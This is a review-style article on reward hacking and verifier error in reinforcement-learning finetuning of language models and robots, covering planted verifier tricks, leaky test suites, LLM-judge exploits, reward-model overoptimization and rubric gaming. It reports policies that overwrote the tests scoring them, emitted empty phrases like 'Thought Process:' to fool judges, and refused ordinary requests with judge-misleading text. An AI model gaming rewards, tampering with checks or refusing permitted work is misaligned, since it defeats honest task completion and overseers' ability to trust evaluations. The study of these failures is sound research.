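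The verifier's initial error rate predicts almost none of these results. The verifier that rewarded the phrase "reason step by" at first passed every right answer and only about 13% of wrong ones, for a Youden's index of about 0.87, yet OLMo ended at 2% with it. With the verifier that passed half of all wrong answers at random, which had an index of 0.5, OLMo reached 87.4%.

Two further experiments support the same conclusion. In one, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but final accuracy was worse, probably because the reward favoured consistent over- or underestimates. In the other, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first included almost all the correct ones. This only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive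 English words.

Making the trick less reliable reduced the collapse. When "python" passed a wrong answer only 80% of the time, neither model fully collapsed, and at 50% neither model exploited it. Occasionally using a correct verifier helped less. Using one on every tenth step was enough that training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but the "python" collapse stopped only when every second step used the correct verifier.

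### How much random error training tolerates

The models in these experiments learned well despite frequent random errors, and larger studies collected in *Checking the Checkers* partly support this result. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, compared with 75.85% when trained with correct rewards. Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole groups, up to 15% of them, and lost less than 2 points. Reversing 10% of individual scores led to a larger loss, between 3.0 and 4.7 points.

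Models differ in how much verifier error they tolerate. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of its rewards, although Youden's index was still 0.4, a level at which the theory predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points with a fixed training budget and a KL penalty. They left out the usual limit on the size of each update, which may account for part of the loss.

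High scores on familiar benchmarks don't prove that the reward taught the model anything. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. One explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems. Another explanation is that the training algorithm strengthened habits the model already had.

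### False positives in a real test suite

Natural errors resemble planted ones in that a weak test suite passes the same wrong program every time, so repeated attempts do not average the error away. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect on MBPP, a public set of short Python tasks. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

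One group of models trained on MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other on about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks. In the main experiment, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps with five random seeds. Zhang repeated the experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and used the larger test set to score both groups on 292 tasks that they had not trained on.

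In the main experiment, models trained on the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training than the other models. On the new tasks, they finished only 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. Both groups improved on the initial policy, by 2.3–2.9 points on the new MBPP tasks and 1.6–1.7 on a second programming benchmark.

Some of the extra reward was not a mistake at all. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests and failed the larger set, and confirmed that 47.57% of them were wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the larger test set or because they ran out of time. Even so, more than a thousand wrong programs earned a reward, and there are several reasons why they did so little harm:

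- A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is useless on another, whereas "Certainly" works on every question. In the largest single source of false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.
- When right and wrong programs both pass, they earn the same reward, so training does not favour the wrong ones. In only 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass was every passing program a false positive.
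- The untrained models already wrote most of the same wrong programs. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, so the policy was not learning to produce more of them.

The training also seems to have moved the policy only a little, since even the better tests raised accuracy by less than 3 points. A longer run or a larger model might lead to an exploit that works across tasks. Zhang doubled the training to 800 steps for the DeepSeek and Llama models and again found no growth in false positives, but the Llama test would probably have missed a rise of about four points. The main experiment also could not reliably detect a difference in accuracy of less than about 1.5 points.

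Larger models have also improved despite incomplete checks. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on programming, logic and mathematics. They scored the models by the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. With GRPO and incomplete checks, the average over five benchmarks rose from 46.9% to 48.9% for the smaller model and from 44.9% to 48.3% for the larger one, and no benchmark score fell.

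On TACO, one of the programming benchmarks, the checks caught 87.9% of wrong programs and rejected no correct ones, so Youden's index was about 0.88. Of the programs that passed before training, 64.5% were wrong, but only because the model rarely wrote a correct one. A score based on 16 attempts can miss a regression, because a model can become less reliable on each attempt and still solve the problem once.

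### Language-model judges

Language models can grade answers that a simple program cannot compare, but their mistakes are often easier to exploit than the program's. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and passed or failed it. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words).

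When the researchers tested the trained policy on 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of its responses consisted only of the phrase "Thought Process:". Almost all the rest were similar openings, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct. Zhao and colleagues do not report true accuracy before or after training, but a response without an answer cannot be right, so final accuracy must be close to zero and any useful initial ability was lost. A small KL penalty during training did not prevent this. The same kinds of empty phrase also produced false positives from many other judges, including commercial ones.

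*Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs and within about 170 steps. The researchers then trained the judge to reject the inputs it had wrongly accepted. This prevented all eight of the collapses they had seen across two datasets, which is good evidence that the judge's false positives caused the collapses.

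A judge's overall accuracy only roughly predicts whether training will make the policy worse. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, also described in *Checking the Checkers*, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. An accuracy of 81% is usually far better than chance, so training should still have helped if the errors were random. The errors probably followed patterns that the policy could exploit.

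A reward can also favour bad behaviour when no judge is involved. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* reports training models on questions about images, including some they should refuse to answer. One reward depended only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. A stronger model rated the quality of the responses from 0 to 10. Compared with the supervised starting model, the average rating fell by 0.98 points for a model with 2 billion parameters and by 0.64 for one with 32 billion. When the reward also depended on keywords from a reference answer, the average rose slightly at every size. The declines are regressions on average, though they depend on the ratings of another fallible model.

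### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics, using as the reward either a rule-based check of the final answer or the product of the step scores from a process reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the policy trained with the rule-based check scored 71.11%, and the policy trained with the process reward model scored 31.16%.

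These figures are the final scores of two separate runs, although *Checking the Checkers* prints them with an arrow between them, as if they were scores before and after training. The policy trained with the process reward model therefore finished 40 points below the one trained with a correct reward. Agrawal and colleagues do not report the untrained model's score, so the size of any regression is unknown. There was no regression only if the untrained model scored 31.16% or lower, in which case training with the correct reward more than doubled its accuracy.

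The policy had learned a style that the process reward model scored highly. In a related analysis, high-scoring wrong solutions tended to be longer and have more steps than low-scoring ones. Length may also have hurt performance directly, because training cut off the small model's answers at 512 tokens.

The same step scores did little harm when Agrawal and colleagues used them only for groups in which every final answer was wrong, and used the correct check in all other cases. GSM8K accuracy was then 71.00%. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.00% even when the process reward model replaced the correct check altogether, compared with 92.33% with the correct check. Size may not be the only reason the larger model did not collapse, since it could also write longer answers and training changed only a small set of added parameters.

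### Whether the policy can reach the error and profit from it

These results are consistent with the idea that a verifier error is dangerous only when the policy can find a behaviour that triggers it, repeat that behaviour across many problems, and get more reward from it than from honest attempts. Random errors are not tied to any behaviour the policy could repeat. The wrong programs in Zhang's study were easy to find, but each was rewarded on only one task. A stock opening meets all three conditions when the judge accepts it for almost any question. True accuracy then depends on whether the response can still include a correct answer, which was possible after "Certainly" but not when the response was only "Thought Process:".

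How easily a policy finds such a behaviour depends on what it did before finetuning. In *Checking the Checkers*, Khalifa and colleagues let models earn a reward by overwriting the tests that scored them. Only two of eight models learned this through reinforcement learning alone, and their true reward levelled off. The researchers then gave six models worked examples to imitate, 1.2% of which contained the trick. Two of these models began using it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed.

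The more often a model's honest attempts pass the verifier, the less it gains from a trick that always passes. Such a trick raises the pass rate by 80 percentage points if honest attempts pass 20% of the time, but by only 8 if they pass 92% of the time. This may help explain why the 7-billion-parameter model was so stable on GSM8K.

But a better policy can also reach verifier errors that a weaker one cannot. Egashira and colleagues repeated their arithmetic experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. The verifier that rewarded "python" did no harm, because the model never wrote the word. Rewarding near misses did more damage than it had to the original models, whose accuracy had levelled off. This model's accuracy eventually fell at every tolerance except the tightest, 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suspect that the model could already produce nearly correct answers,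 so the reward did little to push it towards exact ones.

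## Experiments with learned preference rewards

A program can't judge the quality of a summary the way it can check a sum, so for tasks like summarizing, developers ask people which of two responses they prefer and train a reward model to predict those choices. Researchers don't introduce the errors in such a model deliberately, so they can find them only by measuring true performance, which requires more human judgments or a substitute for them.

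### How comparisons become a score

The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each response a score $r$ and assumes that the gap between two scores sets the probability that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$:

$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88% of the time.

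Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. If a person preferred a response with score $r_w$ to one with score $r_l$, the loss for that comparison is

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}$$

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the preferred response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1.

Adding the same number to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of zero has no meaning until the researchers choose a reference point. The comparisons also constrain the scores only for the kinds of response that people compared, and the reward model extrapolates for all others.

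### Summaries judged by people

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They first trained the policy to imitate summaries that people wrote of their own posts. They then trained a reward model on paid labelers' comparisons of summaries, about 64,800 of which are in the published dataset. Finally, they used PPO to train the policy on the reward model's scores, with a KL penalty.

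With a moderate penalty, reinforcement learning improved the 6.7-billion-parameter policy. Labelers rated 20% of its summaries 7 out of 7 overall before reinforcement learning and 45% after.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" describes a series of policies trained against an earlier version of its reward model, with a range of KL penalties, to test how far optimization could go. Labelers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with further optimization, labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

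This is direct human evidence of overoptimization. Regression probably occurred too, because a negative correlation suggests a large fall compared with the initial gain. But it is unclear from the written account whether the most strongly optimized policies fell below the supervised one.

Stiennon and colleagues also found a systematic error in their reward models that a policy could exploit. They asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether the reward models preferred the results. When the edit made a summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. The trained policies wrote longer summaries. After controlling for length, people preferred them to the human-written summaries about 5 percentage points less often.

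### Replacing the people with a model

Most researchers cannot afford enough human judgments to trace the full rise and fall in a policy's performance as it is trained against a learned reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

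The main policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already trained to follow instructions by imitating human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimized it against each proxy using PPO without a KL penalty and, separately, best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They tracked the gold score, which served as the true reward. The KL divergence of the best-of-$n$ distribution from the initial policy is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$.

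Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)\qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ by method. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fit proxies of every size, while $\beta$ decreased with proxy size, so the peak was later and higher for larger proxies.

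Using more comparisons also helped. With 2,000 comparisons, the average loss on new pairs was 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered it only to 0.684, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

Best-of-$n$ sampling does not update the policy, so the fall in gold score must come from the proxy's errors, not from forgetting or a faulty critic. In the PPO runs, errors in the critic could also have lowered the gold score.

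Gao and colleagues argue that random noise cannot explain the fall in gold score either, since it only slows improvement. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, each extra point of proxy score still adds half a point of gold score on average. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the responses the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

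### When the curves return to the start

Gao and colleagues subtract a constant from each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averages zero. Both formulas give zero at $d=0$. A negative gold score therefore means regression, and the fitted curves imply where it begins.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is

$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd}=\alpha-\beta\ln d-\beta$$

The derivative is zero at the peak, so $\ln d_{\text{peak}}=\alpha/\beta-1$. The curve returns to zero when $\alpha=\beta\ln d$, so $\ln d_{\text{return}}=\alpha/\beta$. The two logarithms differ by 1, so $d_{\text{return}}=e\,d_{\text{peak}}$. Because KL divergence is $d^2$, the policy returns to its starting score at $e^2\approx7.4$ times the KL divergence at its peak.

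For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$. The peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and the return at $d=\alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. The ratios do not depend on $\alpha$ or $\beta$, and neither does the share of the peak gain that remains at each point:

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-$n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
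| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 | 0% | −195% |
| 10 | −48% | −368% |

A policy whose gold score peaks at 10 nats would return to its starting score at about 74 nats. The curve is flat near the top, so overshooting the peak by a factor of two lowers the score only slightly.

Much of this is extrapolation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to about 6 nats, then tested it successfully up to about 10 nats, or 60,000 samples per question. A score would return to its starting value within that range only if it peaked before 2.5 nats, or about 32 samples. They also checked how well the reinforcement-learning curve extended to larger distances, but they had not predicted those results in advance. They describe scores that rise and then decline, but don't identify a run that ended below zero. The factor of 7.4 was therefore derived from the fitted formula rather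 than observed.

The formula also has an infinite slope at the origin, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds there. This matters less for the calculation, which fixes the starting score at zero and requires the curve to be accurate only between its peak and its return to that score.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with a more competent 6-billion-parameter policy, it started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If both curves keep the fitted form, both policies also return to their starting scores at about the same KL divergence. This is consistent with the earlier worked example, where the point of return depends on the share of failures that are false positives, which a larger model does not necessarily change. However, the experiment is a weak test because it compared only two policy sizes.

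### What a gold reward can show about human judgment

A gold reward model can score every response at every stage of training, including the start. Using one isolates what a proxy fails to learn from a limited set of comparisons. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, this test leaves out any difference between the labels and what people actually want. They also warn that reward models may be strongly correlated with one another. The test doesn't penalize a proxy for a mistake it shares with the gold model, though a human judge might.

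The policy can also learn to fool the gold model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others first wrote out their reasoning. They then trained policies against the smaller judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

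With judges that gave a score immediately, most policies followed the familiar pattern of coming close to their training judge's maximum score while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but did not prevent it.

Policies trained with judges that had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning got very high gold scores. The researchers read 100 responses from one of these policies, finetuned from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests and surrounded the refusals with text that misled the judge. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target this trick did not stop it.

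The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which chose the policy's responses over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in a public test of creative writing. A policy that refuses to write an essay on good habits is less useful than one that writes it, so this looks like a severe regression, even though the gold score rose substantially. Liu and colleagues did not have people score the policy before and after training, so the size of the regression is unknown.

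Human evaluation is feasible on a smaller scale. LMArena, an organization that collects people's votes on chatbot responses, finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with nine reward models and compared the results using 12,190 votes. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes this experiment, which shows how to test a reward model by its effect on a policy. But the experiment produced only one finetuned model per reward, so it cannot show whether response quality rises and then falls as finetuning continues.

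### KL penalties

Developers use a KL penalty partly to keep the policy near the responses that the reward model learned to score. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the proxy score that a policy could reach at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The policy settled earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, much as it would have if training had been stopped early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

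A strong enough penalty can prevent overoptimization, but it can also limit improvement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with open models and reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. A penalty coefficient of 0.2 stopped the gold score from falling, but it also prevented a significant part of the possible gain. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a penalty did not stop gold scores from falling under judges that gave a score immediately.

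Training runs with similar KL divergence from the initial policy can also produce very different results. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares models of three sizes trained with a method that does not keep them close to the initial policy. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely, while the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models reached similar KL values without collapsing immediately.

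Low logged KL values are not reassuring on their own, because training programs may measure KL divergence differently. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO against a proxy reward lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 test questions. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly and corrected only 4 earlier errors, so at least 44% of its answers were correct before training. Its answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

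Early in the run, accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the logged KL divergence was only 0.007. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome can change by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If 0.007 were the divergence between whole responses, sampled as in training, accuracy could have moved only about 6 points from its initial level. Chance may explain part of the drop on so few questions, but the logged value is more likely an average per token. Such an average would be far smaller than the whole-response divergences in the gold-model experiments.

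### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that fools one of them may not fool the rest. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. They combined the scores in three ways:

- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, proportional to the variance of the scores

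The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. In the main experiments, each proxy had 44 million.

For best-of-$n$ sampling, taking the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models or penalizing disagreement among them kept the gold score from falling up to 12,500 samples per question. Ensembles improved the final score over the average result from a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy, because one very high score can pull up the mean.

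Under PPO, the two cautious methods reduced the fall but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without a noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered performance, and the ensemble recovered most of that loss. These gains are measured against training with a single reward model, not against the initial policy, so they do not show how often an ensemble prevents a regression.

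Penalizing disagreement within an ensemble of reward models does not correct errors that all the models share. Reward models that start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same comparisons will probably share many errors. If labelers tend to choose longer responses, for example, all the models can learn to favour length without disagreeing.

### Retraining the reward model

New comparisons can correct errors that the old ones missed. In this approach, labelers compare responses from the current policy, the developers update the reward model, and training continues. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances $d$ add up. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, the total gain is

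$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\right)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k)$$

The extra term, $\beta d\ln k$, is the benefit of retraining. With it, the policy's score peaks and returns to its starting value at $k$ times the original values of $d$, or $k^2$ times the KL divergence. Four rounds would allow 16 times the KL divergence before the score fell back to its starting value. This figure is calculated, not measured, and Gao and colleagues expect the calculation to fail when the rounds become too short. Retraining leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, so it does not recover the part of the gain lost to random noise.

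The best direct evidence for retraining is the experiment by Li and colleagues, described earlier, in which retraining the judge prevented the policy's collapses. But the retraining fixed a known exploit, and a policy can still find a new one between rounds of retraining. Each round also needs fresh labels.

Researchers disagree about how to tell whether a retrained reward model has improved. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that comparing average proxy and gold scores hides differences among the highest-scoring responses, which have the greatest influence on training. It compares the full score distributions instead.

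Another approach updates the reward model continually, using the policy's internal activations. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy's activations were clearly different for responses that exploited this kind of error than for normal responses, which gives the reward model another way to detect them.

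### Choosing a reward model before training

Standard benchmarks are a poor guide to choosing a reliable reward model before finetuning. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, report that a reward model's score on existing benchmarks correlates only weakly with the performance of policies trained on it. They therefore use overoptimization to assess how benchmarks should be designed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also finds that reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of different quality.

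Two of the judges that Liu and colleagues trained had nearly equal scores for agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect. A small judge that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning scored 85.94, and a larger one that had learned to reason without those examples scored 85.99. Policies trained with the small judge reached very high gold scores through the refusal trick, while policies trained with the larger one fell in gold score. A benchmark measures agreement on existing responses, whereas reinforcement learning searches for the responses that the judge scores highest.

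### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can give a judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a particular question, instead of asking for one overall score. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This makes the reward easier to inspect, but it can be wrong if the judge misapplies a criterion or the rubric omits something important.

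Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then assessed the results. On medical questions before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%.

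With the weak judge, the policy increasingly earned credit it did not deserve. Of the criteria it was newly credited with meeting on medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39% early in training and 65% later. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, so it had overoptimized but not regressed. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 at the end of training and was still improving.

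When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the initial model on 85.8% of questions. When it judged whole responses without a rubric, it preferred the initial model on 78.4%. The trained model's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a 7-point scale, but 2.91 points lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

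When judged without rubrics, all four main policies were worse than the model they started from. The strong judge reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on scientific ones. Whether the policies regressed therefore depends on whether the true reward is rubric compliance or answer quality. Answer quality is closer to what a patient would want, but the evidence comes from model judges and a single training run in each setting.

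The rubrics' weighting is a plausible explanation. About 90% of the weight rewarded a response for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content, so a policy can collect most of the reward by adding material. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies a related weakness in weighted sums, which let a response make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones.

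Some proposed remedies change the rubric instead of the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at every training step, so the policy cannot keep optimizing for the same set of criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the rubric before training. Both approaches still require judging whole responses, because a criterion nobody thought of is missing from every version of the rubric.

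### Whether the 2022 curves still hold

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same general pattern of performance rising and then falling across model sizes and in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In those methods, performance can start to fall before the first pass through the training data is complete.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment on a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm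 fitted almost as well.

The theory also suggests that the useful KL divergence, or how far a policy can safely move, grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more nats. The pattern persisted when about a third of the labels were reversed at random.

In theory, regression cannot happen on average if the proxy score of each response equals its expected gold score given the comparisons. Any policy's expected gold score then equals its expected proxy score, so raising one raises the other. More optimization may bring no further gain, but it does no harm. A real reward model, however, can be too confident about responses unlike those in its training data, and a policy can exploit this error.

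Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ sampling and exponential reweighting of sampled responses, but did not train a policy. Their results support the early rise and the value of more data, but do not test the reinforcement-learning curve that gives the factor of 7.4. The evidence for that factor still comes from GPT-3 models trained with PPO.

The policies that learned to fool gpt-oss-120b did not follow this pattern. Their gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly. The fitted curves cannot take this shape because their slope only decreases as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues had warned that their scaling laws might fail once policies could actively manipulate the reward model.

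## Training physical robots with learned visual rewards

When a model judges a robot's attempts from camera images, its output sets the reward and often also determines when an attempt ends and what the robot does next. A wrong judgment can therefore corrupt the data the robot collects afterward as well as the reward.

### How a model scores a video against an instruction

Most recent visual rewards build on a vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text. Developers give it frames from the robot's camera and the instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", and get a score from its output.

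The simplest learned visual reward comes from a yes-or-no question about one image. *Robot Fine-Tuning Made Easy* (Yang, Mark and colleagues, 2023) uses this method in a system called RoboFuME. GPT-4 first turns the instruction into a question, such as whether the cabbage is in the sink. A smaller model, MiniGPT-4, then receives the question and the current camera image, and the image counts as a success if "yes" is a more probable answer than "no".

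RoboReward, a model built by Lee and colleagues, scores the video of a whole attempt once, at the end. A score of 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement, and 5 means it met every requirement. Robometer, from Liang and colleagues, scores each frame during the attempt, estimating progress between 0 and 1 and, separately, the probability that the task is complete.

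Policies can learn more easily from graded progress scores than from pass-or-fail judgments. Lee and colleagues finetuned the same vision-language model to predict either progress or success, then used each prediction as the reward in three simulated tasks. Policies trained on predicted progress did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's true reward, while those trained on predicted success did much worse. This is plausibly because a wrong pass or fail reverses the whole reward, whereas a wrong progress score is often off by only one level.

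### Why failures are hard to recognize

The largest collections of robot video consist mostly of successes. Open X-Embodiment pools about a million demonstrations from many laboratories, in which a person or an expert policy does the task properly. A reward model trained only on these videos and their original instructions could score perfectly in training by giving every attempt a 5.

Lee and colleagues therefore created examples of failure and partial success from the recordings of successes, either by changing the instruction paired with a video or by cutting the video short. For example, a recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot, and a partial success if it is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf. They also added 7,337 recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people scored real attempts by robot policies,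 bringing the total to 45,072 training examples.

The artificial failures improved the model's scores on a benchmark that contains many failures of the same kind. Without them, the average error of the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale. But on the RoboArena part of the benchmark, where robots had failed naturally, leaving out the artificial failures made almost no difference (0.80 against 0.81). This may be because relabelled videos show a robot competently doing something else and shortened ones show it competently doing part of the task, so neither kind includes errors like a gripper closing just beside a handle.

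Liang and colleagues' model learns from pairs of videos which attempt was better, so it can use real failures without anyone scoring how much progress they made. They also reversed parts of successful videos to imitate a robot undoing its own work. They measured how well the model ranked failed, partial and successful attempts in unfamiliar scenes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no agreement. The model scored about 0.3 when trained on progress alone, just over 0.5 with comparisons added, and 0.64 with real failures added as well.

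Even a model designed for robotics can miss the event that determines success. Lee and colleagues give three examples from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks to an attempt in which the arm was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was supposed to put it on. This is the same mistake as giving a passing score when a cup is only held in front of a shelf. When asked to describe the closed-drawer video, the model reported that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled. The video did not clearly show either action, so the model had apparently filled in what usually happens next.

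A competent policy probably fails mostly at the last step, where the video looks most like a success, so mistakes of this kind would matter more for it.

### The same video with a different instruction

A visual reward can also give the same video a different score when only the wording of the instruction changes. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions for real robot videos from the RoboReward benchmark. They kept a rewording only if none of three language models flagged a change in meaning, which left 21,673 rewordings. The table shows how often the same video received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5).

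| Scoring model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Describing the goal instead of the action, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 3.4% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |

Larger models were not reliably more consistent. With synonyms, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL gave contradictory outputs on 15.3% of videos and the 235-billion-parameter version on 20.3%. Training on scored robot videos seems to have helped RoboReward, although its training data came from the same sources as the test videos.

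In finetuning, developers usually choose one instruction and use it for the whole run. If its wording leads the reward model to count a toy hovering over a towel as a success, it will have the same effect on every attempt, so the error is systematic. Jeung and colleagues did not train policies, but they used the reward models to choose the best of several recorded attempts. Among models with similar average error, those that contradicted themselves more often also chose worse attempts.

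### Early defences against exploited classifiers

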